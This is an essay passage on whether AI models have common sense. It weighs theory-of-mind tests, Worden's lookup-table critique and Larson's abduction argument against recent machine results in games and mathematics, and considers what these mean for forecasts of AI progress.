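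When later researchers spelled out for the models what a transparent bag implies, many of the errors disappeared. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the models could represent beliefs but lacked the knowledge of the world needed to tell when a belief would change. If they are right, the models have this one ability, but much of what the critics say is also true. People don't need to be told that they can see through a transparent bag. The models had trouble connecting an everyday fact with the question, as Sonnet 4.5 did with the car wash.

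GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the example is weak evidence about current models. It does show why treating understanding as a matter of degree won't end the dispute. Mitchell and Krakauer, and even Searle, already accept that human understanding comes in degrees. A critic can grant that a model understands a little about beliefs and still hold that its knowledge is too poorly connected to count as common sense.

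### A critic's answer

Robert Worden, of the Active Inference Institute, would not accept even a long list of successes. In *AI and World Models* (2026), he imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests but might fail the 121st, because nothing links one entry to the next. We trust a pocket calculator after far fewer tests because we know its method and can prove that it works for any two numbers.

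Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table. A full description of it would list billions of connection weights, and the only way to find out what it does with a new input would be to run it. So when a network passes a test, "it has only passed that test case, and nothing more".

That goes too far. Nobody has a theory of every connection in a human brain, but we let people drive after a short test, and we are usually right to. A trained network is also not merely a table. Nanda and colleagues didn't need to know every weight in Othello-GPT to work out how it represents its board, and they could predict how its moves would change when they edited one disc.

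Worden's argument is much stronger when combined with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's. We can trust a short driving test because we know from long experience what else people can do if they can park and change lanes. If machine intelligence is strange, that experience doesn't carry over, and a machine that passes the same test may fail in ways no examiner would think to test. Waymo's cars, for example, had an excellent safety record when they began driving past stopped school buses. The strangeness used to excuse odd failures is therefore also a reason to demand more testing, and to choose the tests without assuming that a machine's weaknesses will resemble ours.

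### From common sense to forecasts

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that machines were nowhere near human-level intelligence because they couldn't make the everyday guesses that common sense depends on. He called such guesses abduction, which means leaping to an explanation that neither rules nor past regularities supply, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the centre. Larson held that nobody knew how to program abduction, so human-level AI would need a scientific breakthrough that no one could predict.

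*Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, William Hasselberger's review of the book in The New Atlantis, shows how quickly such an argument can become outdated. It presents the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" as a real problem for AI, two years after RoBERTa did well on the Winograd schemas, which are sentences of the same kind. Hasselberger could fairly answer that RoBERTa's score didn't prove it had common sense, but in that case failures on such sentences were never a sound basis for a forecast either.

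Recent results also count against Larson's claim about abduction. GPT-6 Astra guesses the rules of unfamiliar ARC games and revises its guesses as it plays. Moshkovitz described the central construction in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as completely new. A defender of Larson can point out that games and theorems give clear feedback, which a detective or a historian lacks. That is a fair limit on the evidence, but it still grants that machines can make abductive leaps where they can check the result, and this weaker position gives much less support to the view that powerful AI is far off.

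A second weakness in the inference is that a system may not need humanlike understanding to have large effects. The proof that the permanent has no fast algebraic method holds whether or not Claude understood it. Hasselberger, who thinks Larson's critique of AI doesn't go far enough, worries mainly that courts, hospitals and intelligence agencies are handing decisions to systems that lack common sense. If he is right, the lack of common sense makes powerful AI more dangerous without making it any further off.

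Chilson and Schwitzgebel relay the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people may be caught off guard if they expect machines to become like us before they surpass us. A system that still makes silly mistakes about car washes could already be far ahead of us at something important, and people waiting for those mistakes to stop would notice this too late.

The critics' inference has some force for forecasts about jobs. A report that buries its main finding needs a person to rewrite it, and a robot that drops one object in four can't run a kitchen alone. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They add that in February their colleague Anson Ho tried to hand over his work to AI. The AI failed every task, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

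Experts have trouble forecasting results even in mathematics, where everyday common sense hardly matters. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, thought someone might soon improve on this, or that a long period without improvement might suggest it was the best possible. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove it was the best possible for methods based on ordinary arithmetic, as an OpenAI model did about a month later.
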